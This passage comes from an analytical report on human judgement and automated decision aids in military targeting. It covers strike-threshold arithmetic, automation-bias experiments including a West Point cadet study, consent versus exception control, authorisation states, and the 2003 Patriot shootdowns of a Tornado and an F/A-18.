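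Unlike an observation, a forecast also expires. "Heat source at this position, 14:02" will still be true tomorrow, even if it is no longer useful. "Will cross by 14:25" can be judged true or false by 14:25, and after that the symbol on the far bank should stay on the map only if an observation supports it.

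## Recommendations: what advice adds to information, and what it does to judgement

At the bridge, the analysis was "enemy armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" and the recommendation was an artillery strike. To get from the analysis to the recommendation, somebody has to decide how bad it would be to hit the wrong vehicle, which no camera can measure.

### The value judgement inside "engage"

Let p be the chance that the target is genuine. Let B be the benefit of hitting a genuine target and C the harm of hitting a wrong one, both in the same units and both compared with holding fire. A strike then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, and holding fire has a value of zero. The strike is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

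p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a commander judges the harm of hitting a civilian lorry to be three times the benefit of hitting an enemy vehicle, so C = 3B. Her threshold is 3/4, and since p is 0.8, the advice is "engage". A second commander judges the harm to be nine times the benefit, so his threshold is 9/10 and the advice is "hold". They have the same picture and accept the 80 per cent figure, and neither has made a factual mistake. The advice changes from "engage" to "hold" when C passes 4B.

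The benefit can also change while the picture stays the same. If the vehicle is about to open fire on a friendly patrol, destroying it might be worth three times as much as before. For the second commander, C is now only three times B, so his threshold falls from 90 to 75 per cent and he should engage. Software that has no data about the patrol will keep recommending "hold", even though its identification is as accurate as before.

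The ratio of C to B can also be worked out from the cut-off. If software recommends a strike whenever p exceeds a fixed value t, it treats C as t / (1 − t) times B, whether or not anyone intended that.

| Cut-off for recommending a strike | Harm of a wrong strike, as a multiple of the benefit of a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Raising the cut-off from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the weight on a mistaken strike, though the engineer who makes the change may think of it as a small technical adjustment. Raising it from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies that weight by five. An operator who sees only the word "engage" cannot tell which row of the table the software is using. The launcher detector in the previous section was right in 19 per cent of its alerts, so an alert from it would justify a strike only if C were less than about a quarter of B.

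The label "armoured vehicle" contains the same sort of value judgement, because it appears only when a score passes a threshold that somebody set with the consequences of errors in mind. But the developer can remove that judgement from an identification by showing the score instead, which is still useful to the operator. The judgement can't be removed from a recommendation, because without some values for B and C there is no reason to prefer one option to another.

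The formula leaves out a good deal, including every option except striking and holding. Suppose a second drone could identify the vehicle with certainty, but there is a chance q that the vehicle escapes in the meantime. Looking first is then worth p(1 − q)B. With p = 0.8 and C = 3B, an immediate strike is worth 0.2B, so looking first is better if q is below 75 per cent. The recommendation to engage, though right when the only options were striking and holding, would therefore be wrong in most circumstances if the operator could also look first.

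The formula also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm to civilians. The law of armed conflict doesn't work that way, and US targeting doctrine forbids using a numeric process alone to decide on a strike that may harm civilians. A strike can pass the formula's threshold and still be unlawful. The formula helps show what a recommendation needs besides facts, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whether to fire artillery.

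### Four experiments on status and advice

An operator who sees the recommendation "engage" could in principle ask how likely the identification is to be right, weigh the consequences herself, and then decide. Since 1990 several teams have tested whether people do this when the advice is wrong. Their experiments compare two kinds of aid. A status aid describes or diagnoses the situation, so in this report's terms it supplies information and analysis. The other kind, which researchers call a recommendation, command or decision aid, tells people what to do.

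Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave 32 people a simulated air-defence task of identifying aircraft and deciding whether to engage them. An aid supplied either the aircraft's status or a recommendation, and it was sometimes wrong. Wrong recommendations harmed the participants' performance more than wrong status information did.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how 27 pilots handled in-flight icing, a hazard that is especially dangerous to misdiagnose. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are partly opposite, since a pilot lowers the nose for wing ice and raises it for tail ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Each flew 20 simulated approaches, and the experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

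Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. When the information was inaccurate, they performed worse than pilots who had no aid. The loss was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. The effect of unfamiliar conditions matters for military use, because that is when a pilot has most reason to want advice and is least able to notice that it is wrong.

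In a visual search task with 24 participants, Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) compared cues that gave information with cues that gave an instruction, "fire" or "no fire". Here too, wrong instructions harmed performance more than wrong information did.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran the study closest to the bridge example. Their 18 participants worked on a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One form of support supplied relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. The support was right about 80 per cent of the time in one condition and about 60 per cent in the other. People decided faster with reliable support than by hand. When the support was wrong, all three kinds of recommendation reduced accuracy more than information did in the more reliable condition, while both information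 and recommendations reduced it in the less reliable one.

A likely reason for the shared finding is the direction in which the operator has to reason. If the display shows "ice on the tail", the pilot still has to work out what to do, and while doing so she may notice that the controls don't feel like a tail problem. If it shows "raise the nose", she can act at once. To check that command, she has to work backwards to the situation that would justify it and compare that with what she can see and feel. Under time pressure, this is extra work that nobody has asked her to do.

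Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Anyone who follows a wrong command makes an error, whereas a wrong status report leads to an error only if the person also draws the obvious conclusion from it. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if people trusted both displays equally. The explanation makes no difference to a commander, since the wrong vehicle is hit either way, but a designer needs to know it because training people to be more sceptical would reduce only the part of the gap that comes from trust.

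The experiments are also small. Suppose six of nine pilots in one group make a certain mistake and three of nine in another. If the displays made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Repeating the task many times with each person helps, and it helps more that four teams found the same pattern in different tasks. Still, these were simulations, mostly simple ones, in which no participant could kill anybody and the experimenters decided how often the aid failed.

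There is also contrary evidence from an experiment in Berlin, in which psychologists had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed each fault. Half the students then made the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid made it once they had confirmed it. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who met this failure during the day accepted the diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned everybody that the aid was imperfect. The type of aid made no detectable difference. Those seven had looked at only 61.5 per cent of the readings needed to check the diagnosis, while the other nine had looked at all of them.

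This doesn't refute the other four studies, because 32 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Also, each diagnosis in the Berlin task pointed directly to a particular repair, so anyone who accepted the diagnosis had little left to decide. The same may happen in a battery where a "hostile" label always leads to an engagement. The label is formally an analysis, but if nobody makes a further decision after reading it, it works as a recommendation based on whatever values the people who set the threshold had in mind.

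### When advice is still worth having

The finding that wrong advice does more harm than wrong status is often read as a case for showing people only status. That doesn't follow, because correct advice may also do more good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators without an aid are right in 70 per cent of cases, and that the two aids have these effects:

| | When the aid is right | When the aid is wrong | Average if the aid is right 60% of the time | Average if the aid is right 90% of the time |
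|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 80% | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| Advice | 90% | 40% | 70% | 85% |

When an aid is right 60 per cent of the time, status information is slightly better than advice, and advice is no better than having no aid. At 90 per cent, advice is clearly better on average, although it is still 20 points worse when the aid fails. The two are equal on average when the aid is right two times in three. A designer therefore can't choose between them from an experiment that reports only the failures.

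These averages count every error equally, whatever the values of B and C. If most of the remaining errors are strikes on the wrong vehicle under the advice aid and missed targets under the status aid, a commander for whom C = 9B could reasonably prefer status even with the more reliable aid.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the automation in each experiment by its degree, which rises as the automation takes over later stages of the four-stage model or does more of the work within a stage. A higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and, less clearly, lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed. The losses were most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to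 selecting an action, which is the boundary between analysis and recommendation.

This is better evidence than any of the single experiments, because a pattern across 18 studies is unlikely to come from one odd task or one unlucky sample. But a meta-analysis covers only the kind of work that its studies examined. Jamieson and Skraaning make this objection in a reply to another human-factors researcher, Kaber. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues used reasonable criteria for choosing studies, but doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They would rather study complex work directly and draw design principles from the findings. In 2020 they reported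 that the trade-off was absent when nuclear-plant operators worked in a realistic simulator.

One such result can't show that the trade-off never occurs in complex work. Trained crews with written procedures and colleagues who check each other may be good at catching wrong advice, and experiments with professional crews are usually small. But the result does mean that anyone who applies a laboratory figure to a headquarters needs to show that it holds there. A targeting cell with a dozen specialists, a lawyer and an hour to spare is more like a control room than like a student at a screen. A gunner with eight seconds and one display is more like the student, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide in that case.

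The experiments described so far concern aids that give wrong advice, but an aid can also fail to give any. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compare the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, looking at the first failure after a run of correct performance. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency, which is a failure to keep checking because the automation has worked so far. At the bridge, incorrect advice is a recommendation to strike a civilian lorry, and missing advice is a screen that shows no recommendation while an enemy vehicle crosses. Checking every recommendation carefully protects an operator against incorrect advice but not against missing advice.

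Many people would like advice and information together. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes a study in which Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio asked hundreds of students how satisfied they would be with different forms of advice from a friend on fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for. They concluded that advisers should at least supply information along with their recommendations. However, satisfaction with a friend's advice is very different from accuracy in a fire-control post, and an operator shown both information and a recommendation may read only the recommendation.

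### West Point cadets and an identification aid

Most of the research described so far used students or civilian professionals, so it is unclear whether military people behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from an earlier run of the same experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn carried out in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published in 2024. To match the cadets, the later study included only participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

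Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, judging by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of ten or seven seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer and then, in eight of the nine experimental conditions, received a message that an AI algorithm or a human analyst had identified the aircraft as friendly or as enemy. They were also told that this source either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The identification was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

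In the terms used here, that message is an analysis, because it gives an identity but proposes no action and contains no view of B or C. The study therefore measures how readily cadets adopt somebody else's identification, not how they would respond to advice to fire. The status experiments give some reason to expect more errors with such advice.

Kahn and colleagues counted how often people changed a right answer to match wrong AI advice, which they call automation bias, and how often people failed to change their answer to match correct AI advice, which they call algorithm aversion. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to determine the answer.

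| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to match correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following wrong advice, when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The authors conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than similar civilians, but no less reluctant to accept correct advice.

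The percentages are shares of all easy trials with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Most readers will want to know how often people followed the advice when it was wrong. The last row of the table answers that better, because it comes from a statistical model that the authors fitted to the wrong-advice trials alone. In those trials, about one cadet in twelve followed the advice, against more than one in six of the public, so the cadets' error rate was still less than half the public's.

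The figure for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, then failing to switch in 229 of them is a rate of 89 per cent. Cadets are very unlikely to have refused good advice that often. In most of those trials, the cadet probably had the right answer already and so had nothing to switch to, but the count includes these trials. The 44 and 45 per cent are therefore not rates at which people turned down advice they needed.

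A rough calculation suggests that the cadets may in fact have been more willing than the public to accept a correction when they needed one. It assumes that each group's first answers in the easy rounds were right as often as its answers in the practice rounds, which was 77 per cent of the time for the cadets and 52 per cent for the public. The cadets would then have started with a wrong answer and received correct advice in about 59 trials, and they switched in about 29 of them, or half. The public would have been in that position in about 382 trials and switched in about 78, or a fifth.

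This estimate is uncertain. The practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, so first answers were probably worse in the real rounds. The split between correct and wrong advice was also random, and ten more or ten fewer correct-advice trials would change the 29 to 39 or 19. The raw data record each participant's first answer, so counting those answers would settle the matter. Until somebody reports that count, there is little support for the finding that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

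The authors also found that cadets paid attention to how the message described its source. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the source had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still undergoing it, while for the public the two rates were almost the same. Whether the source was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference to either group. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

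Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in general people should rely more on a thoroughly tested system. In this experiment, however, the tested source was right no more often than the untested one, and the cadets had no feedback that could have shown them this, so they were responding to a statement about testing. Outside the laboratory, how reliable such a statement is depends on who wrote it and whether the tests resembled the present situation.

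### From cadets to officers in combat

The cadets' advantage might come from their training, as the authors suggest, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets scored much higher than the public on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They were also warier in some respects. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

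But the same statistical model counts against the simplest version of that explanation. After adjustment for group, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, and neither did accuracy in the practice rounds, age or sex. If knowing about AI protected people, the better-informed members of each group should have made fewer errors, but the model showed no such tendency. Horowitz and Kahn had found a curved relationship in their full sample of 9,000, with people who knew a little about AI more prone to over-reliance than people who knew a lot. A straight-line model could miss such a curve, so the question is open.

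The groups also differed in ways unrelated to AI courses. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The two surveys were three years apart, and in that time chatbots became familiar to almost everyone. The authors reply that the aircraft task is the same in any year and requires no technical knowledge. That is a fair point about the task, but people's readiness to believe an algorithm may have changed. About 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a few bonus marks, and those who volunteered may be more careful than those who didn't. A comparison with civilian students at an American university, surveyed in the same month as the cadets, would remove several of these doubts.

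The study is at most suggestive about officers in combat. It shows that people training to become officers don't automatically defer to a machine's identification, although the authors note several reasons why officers might defer more than civilians do. But the cadets had no engagement authority, nobody's life depended on their answers, and they used an unfamiliar aid for only ten rounds. An officer in a long campaign may use the same system for months and see it be right hundreds of times. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long experience of correct advice might therefore make the officer worse at noticing when the advice is wrong.

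Exhaustion and stress do not necessarily make people more compliant. In the Berlin experiment, seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day accepted it. Of another 16 who received it at night, after more than 20 hours awake, only one did. The tired students checked more of the readings, apparently because they knew they were tired, and did worse on a secondary task as a result. But they had time to check, which an officer under fire may not have.

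The aids in these experiments displayed an identity, a diagnosis or a short command, without reasons. A language model can add a paragraph of reasons to its recommendation and respond to objections. The reasons might help an operator find a mistake in the recommendation, or they might persuade her to stop looking for one. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

### The cost of turning down good advice

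Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting correct output from military AI can be as harmful as trusting AI too much, though most discussion is about the latter. They cite the USS Vincennes, where, in their account, the Aegis combat system correctly identified an aircraft as an airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own.

The cadet experiment made stubbornness look better than it would be with a good system. The advice was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, so it contained no information about the aircraft and a participant who ignored it lost nothing. If a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time had an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 28 of every 100 aircraft, and the aid would be right on about 21 of those. If she always kept her own answer, she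 would be wrong in almost three out of four disagreements, and these mistakes would make up most of her errors.

The harm those errors do depends on their direction, and the experiment combined the two directions. A cadet who accepts a wrong "enemy" label, or rejects a correct "friendly" one, may fire on her own side. One who accepts a wrong "friendly" label, or rejects a correct "enemy" one, lets an attacker through. Let C be the harm from the first mistake and B the harm from the second. If C is nine times B, a group that makes only the first mistake, at a rate of 4 per cent, does four times as much harm as a group that makes only the second, at a rate of 9 per cent.

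## Proposed and authorised action: where authority enters the software

Suppose every judgement about the bridge is right. The vehicle is an enemy tank, it will cross by 14:25, artillery is the best option, and the proposal on the screen gives the correct grid reference. Battery B is still not permitted to fire. Authorisation is an act by a person with the right to give it, and an accurate proposal can't replace that act. If the gunners fire before the commander has answered, the strike is unauthorised, even if she was about to approve it.

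The commander may refuse the proposal for reasons that are not in the software. A ceasefire may start at 14:10, or an aircraft may already be on its way to the same tank. Neither makes the proposal inaccurate. A commander with the proper authority can also order a strike on what turns out to be a civilian lorry. Whether she acted lawfully depends on what she knew and what she checked.

### What an authorisation has to fix

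A usable authorisation settles at least six things, and each can fail separately.

| Element | At the bridge | When the order no longer covers the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | The commander who holds engagement authority for vehicles in this area | She never held that authority, or a superior has withdrawn it |
| Who receives it | Battery B | Another battery fires |
| Target | The tank at the east end of the bridge | The vehicle in the sights is a different one, or its crew has surrendered |
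| Means | Two artillery rounds | The battery fires six |
| Limits | No civilians within 200 metres | A bus drives onto the bridge |
| Time | Until 14:20 | It is 14:21 |

A program can compare the battery, the number of rounds and the current time with a stored order. To check the target and the civilians, somebody has to look at the bridge again just before firing. An "approve" button that stores only a yes and a time supports none of these checks.

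The way the order describes the target also matters. If it refers only to "track 417" and the tracker swaps two vehicles, the number moves to the wrong vehicle and the order seems to apply to that one. Adding "tank, east end, stationary since 14:02" to the order gives the gunners a description to compare with the picture.

### When silence becomes approval

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles at MIT, published a scale of ten levels of automation. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for air-defence commanders and designers, gives a later version, which is roughly as follows.

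| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Allows the operator a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out, then informs the operator |
| 8 | Informs the operator afterwards only if asked |
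| 9 | Informs the operator afterwards only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the operator |

At level 5, management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it in time. The two screens could show the same battery, rounds and grid reference, and differ only in whether a button reads "approve" or "veto".

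If the operator does nothing, there is no strike under consent, but there is one under exception. She may be silent because she agrees, because she is looking at another screen, because she can't make up her mind or because her console has failed. After a strike under exception, the record may not show which of these was the reason.

A worked example helps in choosing between consent and exception. Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, 80 of them on genuine targets, and the operator has time to check 60. Assume, generously, that her checks are always right and that the proposals she checks include the same share of genuine targets as the rest. Under consent, she approves the 48 genuine targets she has checked, and no other strikes go ahead. Under exception, she vetoes the 12 mistakes she has checked, and the other 88 strikes go ahead, including 8 on wrong targets. Exception therefore results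 in 32 more correct strikes than consent, but also 8 wrong ones.

As before, let B be the benefit of a correct strike and C the harm of a wrong one. Exception is then better when 32B is greater than 8C, that is, when C is less than four times B. This is the same cut-off as for striking at 80 per cent with no check, because the default affects only the proposals she doesn't reach, and under exception those go ahead unchecked. The cut-off would be the same if she had time to check ten proposals or ninety. Time pressure therefore makes the choice of default more important, but doesn't change which default is better.

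In practice, unusual cases take longest to check, so mistakes are probably more common among the proposals she doesn't reach. If 12 of those 40 were wrong instead of 8, exception would be better only if C were less than 2.3 times B.

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) compared several such arrangements. Participants with no air-defence experience had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones in a simulation. In one condition they identified every aircraft themselves, and in another the computer did. In an override condition, the computer decided and the participant could reverse its decision, which resembles management by exception. In a screening condition, the computer directed the participant to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most.

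Every arrangement that included a person did better than the computer alone when the workload was light, but under a heavy workload people kept making their full contribution only if the computer chose where they should look. The study was small and preliminary, and its design favoured people because one of the five identification cues was available only to them. Still, it suggests that under heavy load a right of veto is more useful when combined with some guidance on what to check.

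Like the four-stage model, the scale leaves out authority. At level 5, a corporal with no engagement authority can press "approve" and the guns will fire, because the software needs only the button press.

### From detected to released

One way to build authority into software is to treat each strike as a sequence of states and list the events that may move it from one to the next. Armed forces use different names and often more steps, but a simple version for the tank looks like this.

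| State | What it means | What may bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The system holds a track | A detector's score passes the threshold |
| Nominated | Somebody has put the vehicle forward as a target | An analyst, or software with permission to do so, submits it |
| Validated | The force may attack this kind of target here | A targeting officer checks the identity, the law, the restrictions and the no-strike list |
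| Proposed | A fully specified action awaits a decision | Staff or software choose the battery, rounds, place and minute |
| Authorised | The holder of engagement authority has ordered it, within limits | She gives the order |
| Released | The battery has fired | The officer at the guns confirms that the order still applies and gives the command |
| Aborted | The strike is off | Anybody in the chain calls a stop, a limit is breached, or it is past 14:20 |

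If the detector's score rises from 80 to 99 per cent, an analyst has a better reason to nominate the vehicle, but the score must not be able to change the strike's status to "authorised", however high it goes. The software also has to be able to return the strike to an earlier status. If the tank moves, the staff need to prepare a new proposal, and if a patrol reports that the vehicle is a tractor, the strike loses its validation as well.

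Management by exception adds another event to the table, because the end of a countdown can release the weapon. Nobody gives an order at that moment, so if the strike is authorised, somebody must have authorised it earlier.

Aborting should be easy, since a mistaken abort usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so at the bridge an abort has to come before the guns fire. Air-defence crews can often destroy a missile they have already fired, but somebody has to give the order. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from a nearby carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", and that word spread that the ship might be firing on its own side. The Navy's investigation found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement,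 the battle watch captain gave no order to break it off, hold fire or cease fire.

### Orders, messages and software categories

Armed forces already use different terms for preparing and acting. A warning order gives notice that another order will follow. In US Army practice, it authorises only planning unless it specifically authorises more. An execute order starts the operation. When an artillery observer asks for fire "at my command", the crews aim, load and report that they are ready, then wait for the word "fire". In air defence, "cover" is the order to track an aircraft and be ready to shoot, and "engage" is the order to shoot. The commands for stopping differ in what happens to missiles already in the air. Under "cease fire" they continue to their targets, while under "hold fire" the crew destroys them if it can.

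Tactical data links, which carry messages between the computers of ships, aircraft and batteries, make the same distinction in their message formats. On Link 16, the main NATO link, one type of message reports an air track with its position and identity. Another type assigns a mission, such as attacking that track, and the recipient replies that he will or cannot comply. A report that a track is hostile is therefore not an order to shoot. But the format can't show whether the sender of an assignment had the authority to give it.

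Safety engineers make a similar distinction. The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (issued in 2012 and amended in 2023), sorts software into five control categories. The bridge examples are illustrations.

| Category | What the software does | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no opportunity for anyone to detect a fault and intervene | Fires the guns at once |
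| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Fires after a countdown |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or somebody else must complete, with independent backups | Aims the guns; an officer fires them |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | Shows "armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" |
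| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | Counts spare tyres |

Moving from consent to exception roughly corresponds to moving from category 3 to category 2. This matters because the category and the severity of a possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. Where a fault could kill, categories 1 and 2 require the most work, category 3 less, and category 4 less again.

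This makes sense if the person in the loop really checks what the software proposes, but that may not always happen. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, concluded in *Patriot Wars* that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If a crew approves everything, software in category 3 has the same effect as software in category 1, though engineers have tested it less. The standard partly allows for this by putting displays that require immediate action from the operator in category 2. But it deals with accidents, not authority, so a system can be in the right category while the wrong person has the authority to fire.

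### Authority given in advance

A commander can authorise a whole class of engagements beforehand instead of approving each one separately. This is called standing authority. Air-defence units work under three common settings. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly. A commander who switches between "tight" and "free" is therefore deciding whether everybody under her may fire at aircraft they have not identified.

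Software can apply a standing authority directly. The Phalanx gun on many warships can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has put it in automatic mode. On ships with the Aegis combat system, officers can enter criteria in advance, such as speed, height and direction, and the system can then engage objects that match. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, makes special provision for this use.

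A person has still given the authority by choosing the class of target, the weapon, the area and the hours, and she can withdraw it. But she hasn't seen the individual target, so the software's classification determines whether her authority covers it. When a commander orders a single strike, the label is evidence for her decision, and she may notice if it is wrong. Under standing authority, a wrong label places the object in the approved class, and the object might not be checked again. The same problem arises when officers approve a list of people selected by software, as journalists have reported of Gaza.

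The class therefore needs a tight definition, such as "anything that dives at this ship from the east at more than three times the speed of sound", which includes few airliners. A looser one, such as "anything that resembles any known anti-radar missile", might include many things that are not missiles.

### The Tornado

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In its crew, a tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile (course slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004). The system has two modes. According to Hawley, in semi-automatic mode it will not fire unless an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it.

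Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing both crew. The aircraft was returning from Iraq and had begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. It seemed to be heading straight for them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

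The battery's crew interrogated the track with their identification friend-or-foe system (IFF) and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew. The battery could send an encrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Since the software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, the crew's check may have repeated evidence the software had already used to choose the symbol. The wider air picture would have been an independent check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit.

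The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because the developers had based them on the many such weapons in use worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

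The published summary doesn't state which mode the battery was in. It describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters. It also says the crew had a minute to decide and then launched the missile, which suggests management by consent, but Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Under management by consent, the crew would have approved a wrong proposal, whereas in automatic mode they would have failed to stop one. The mode matters because these failures need different remedies.

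The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the British inquiry found that they had complied. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation reached the same conclusion and found no negligence. The rules gave the crew authority to fire at anything that reasonably looked like an anti-radiation missile, and the software's broad criteria made a descending Tornado look like one. The British inquiry therefore listed both the criteria and the rules among the contributory factors in the two airmen's deaths.

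### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, after the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They had units switch their launchers to standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

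If this account is right, the standby arrangement, a precaution taken after the first shootdown, helped to cause the second by giving an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have let the launcher fire once somebody approved, but in automatic mode, with a track already selected, it made the launcher fire. The tactical director would have had to remember which mode the system was in to know what his order would do.

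Central Command's account instead suggests that the main error was misidentifying the jet. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that, by this account, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a weak source because it is an unofficial rewrite of a news report, quotes the investigation as finding that the command centre had to launch quickly. The centre ordered the battery to "launch status", and somebody violated the proper procedures for doing so. On this reading, the staff may have intended to fire.

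Hawley was well placed to know, since his team read the inquiry papers and interviewed people involved in Patriot. But he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992, and the incident fits his warning neatly. The two accounts agree that there was no Iraqi missile and that an order about the launchers' status led to the launch. The tactical director's intention is less certain. The agreement of two batteries and a command centre was also weaker evidence than it seemed if all three were relying on tracks produced by the same interference.

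Hawley adds that the crew probably never knew they had engaged an aircraft. The missile they fired carries its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile where the track had been and homed in on the jet instead. In that case, neither an operator nor the battery's software had selected the F/A-18 as a target.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and called it hindsight bias. The pilot's father, in the same rewritten report, put the time between the launch and the hit at under ten seconds. If he was right, the director would have had to notice the launch, doubt the track and order the missile destroyed within that time.

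The board's comments on training are easier to accept. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quotes the board's view that the system was too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard". An Army briefing reached a similar conclusion, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). For twelve years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

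### When seconds decide

The two shootdowns are a strong argument against one way of using automatic fire, but a weaker one against automatic fire in general. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

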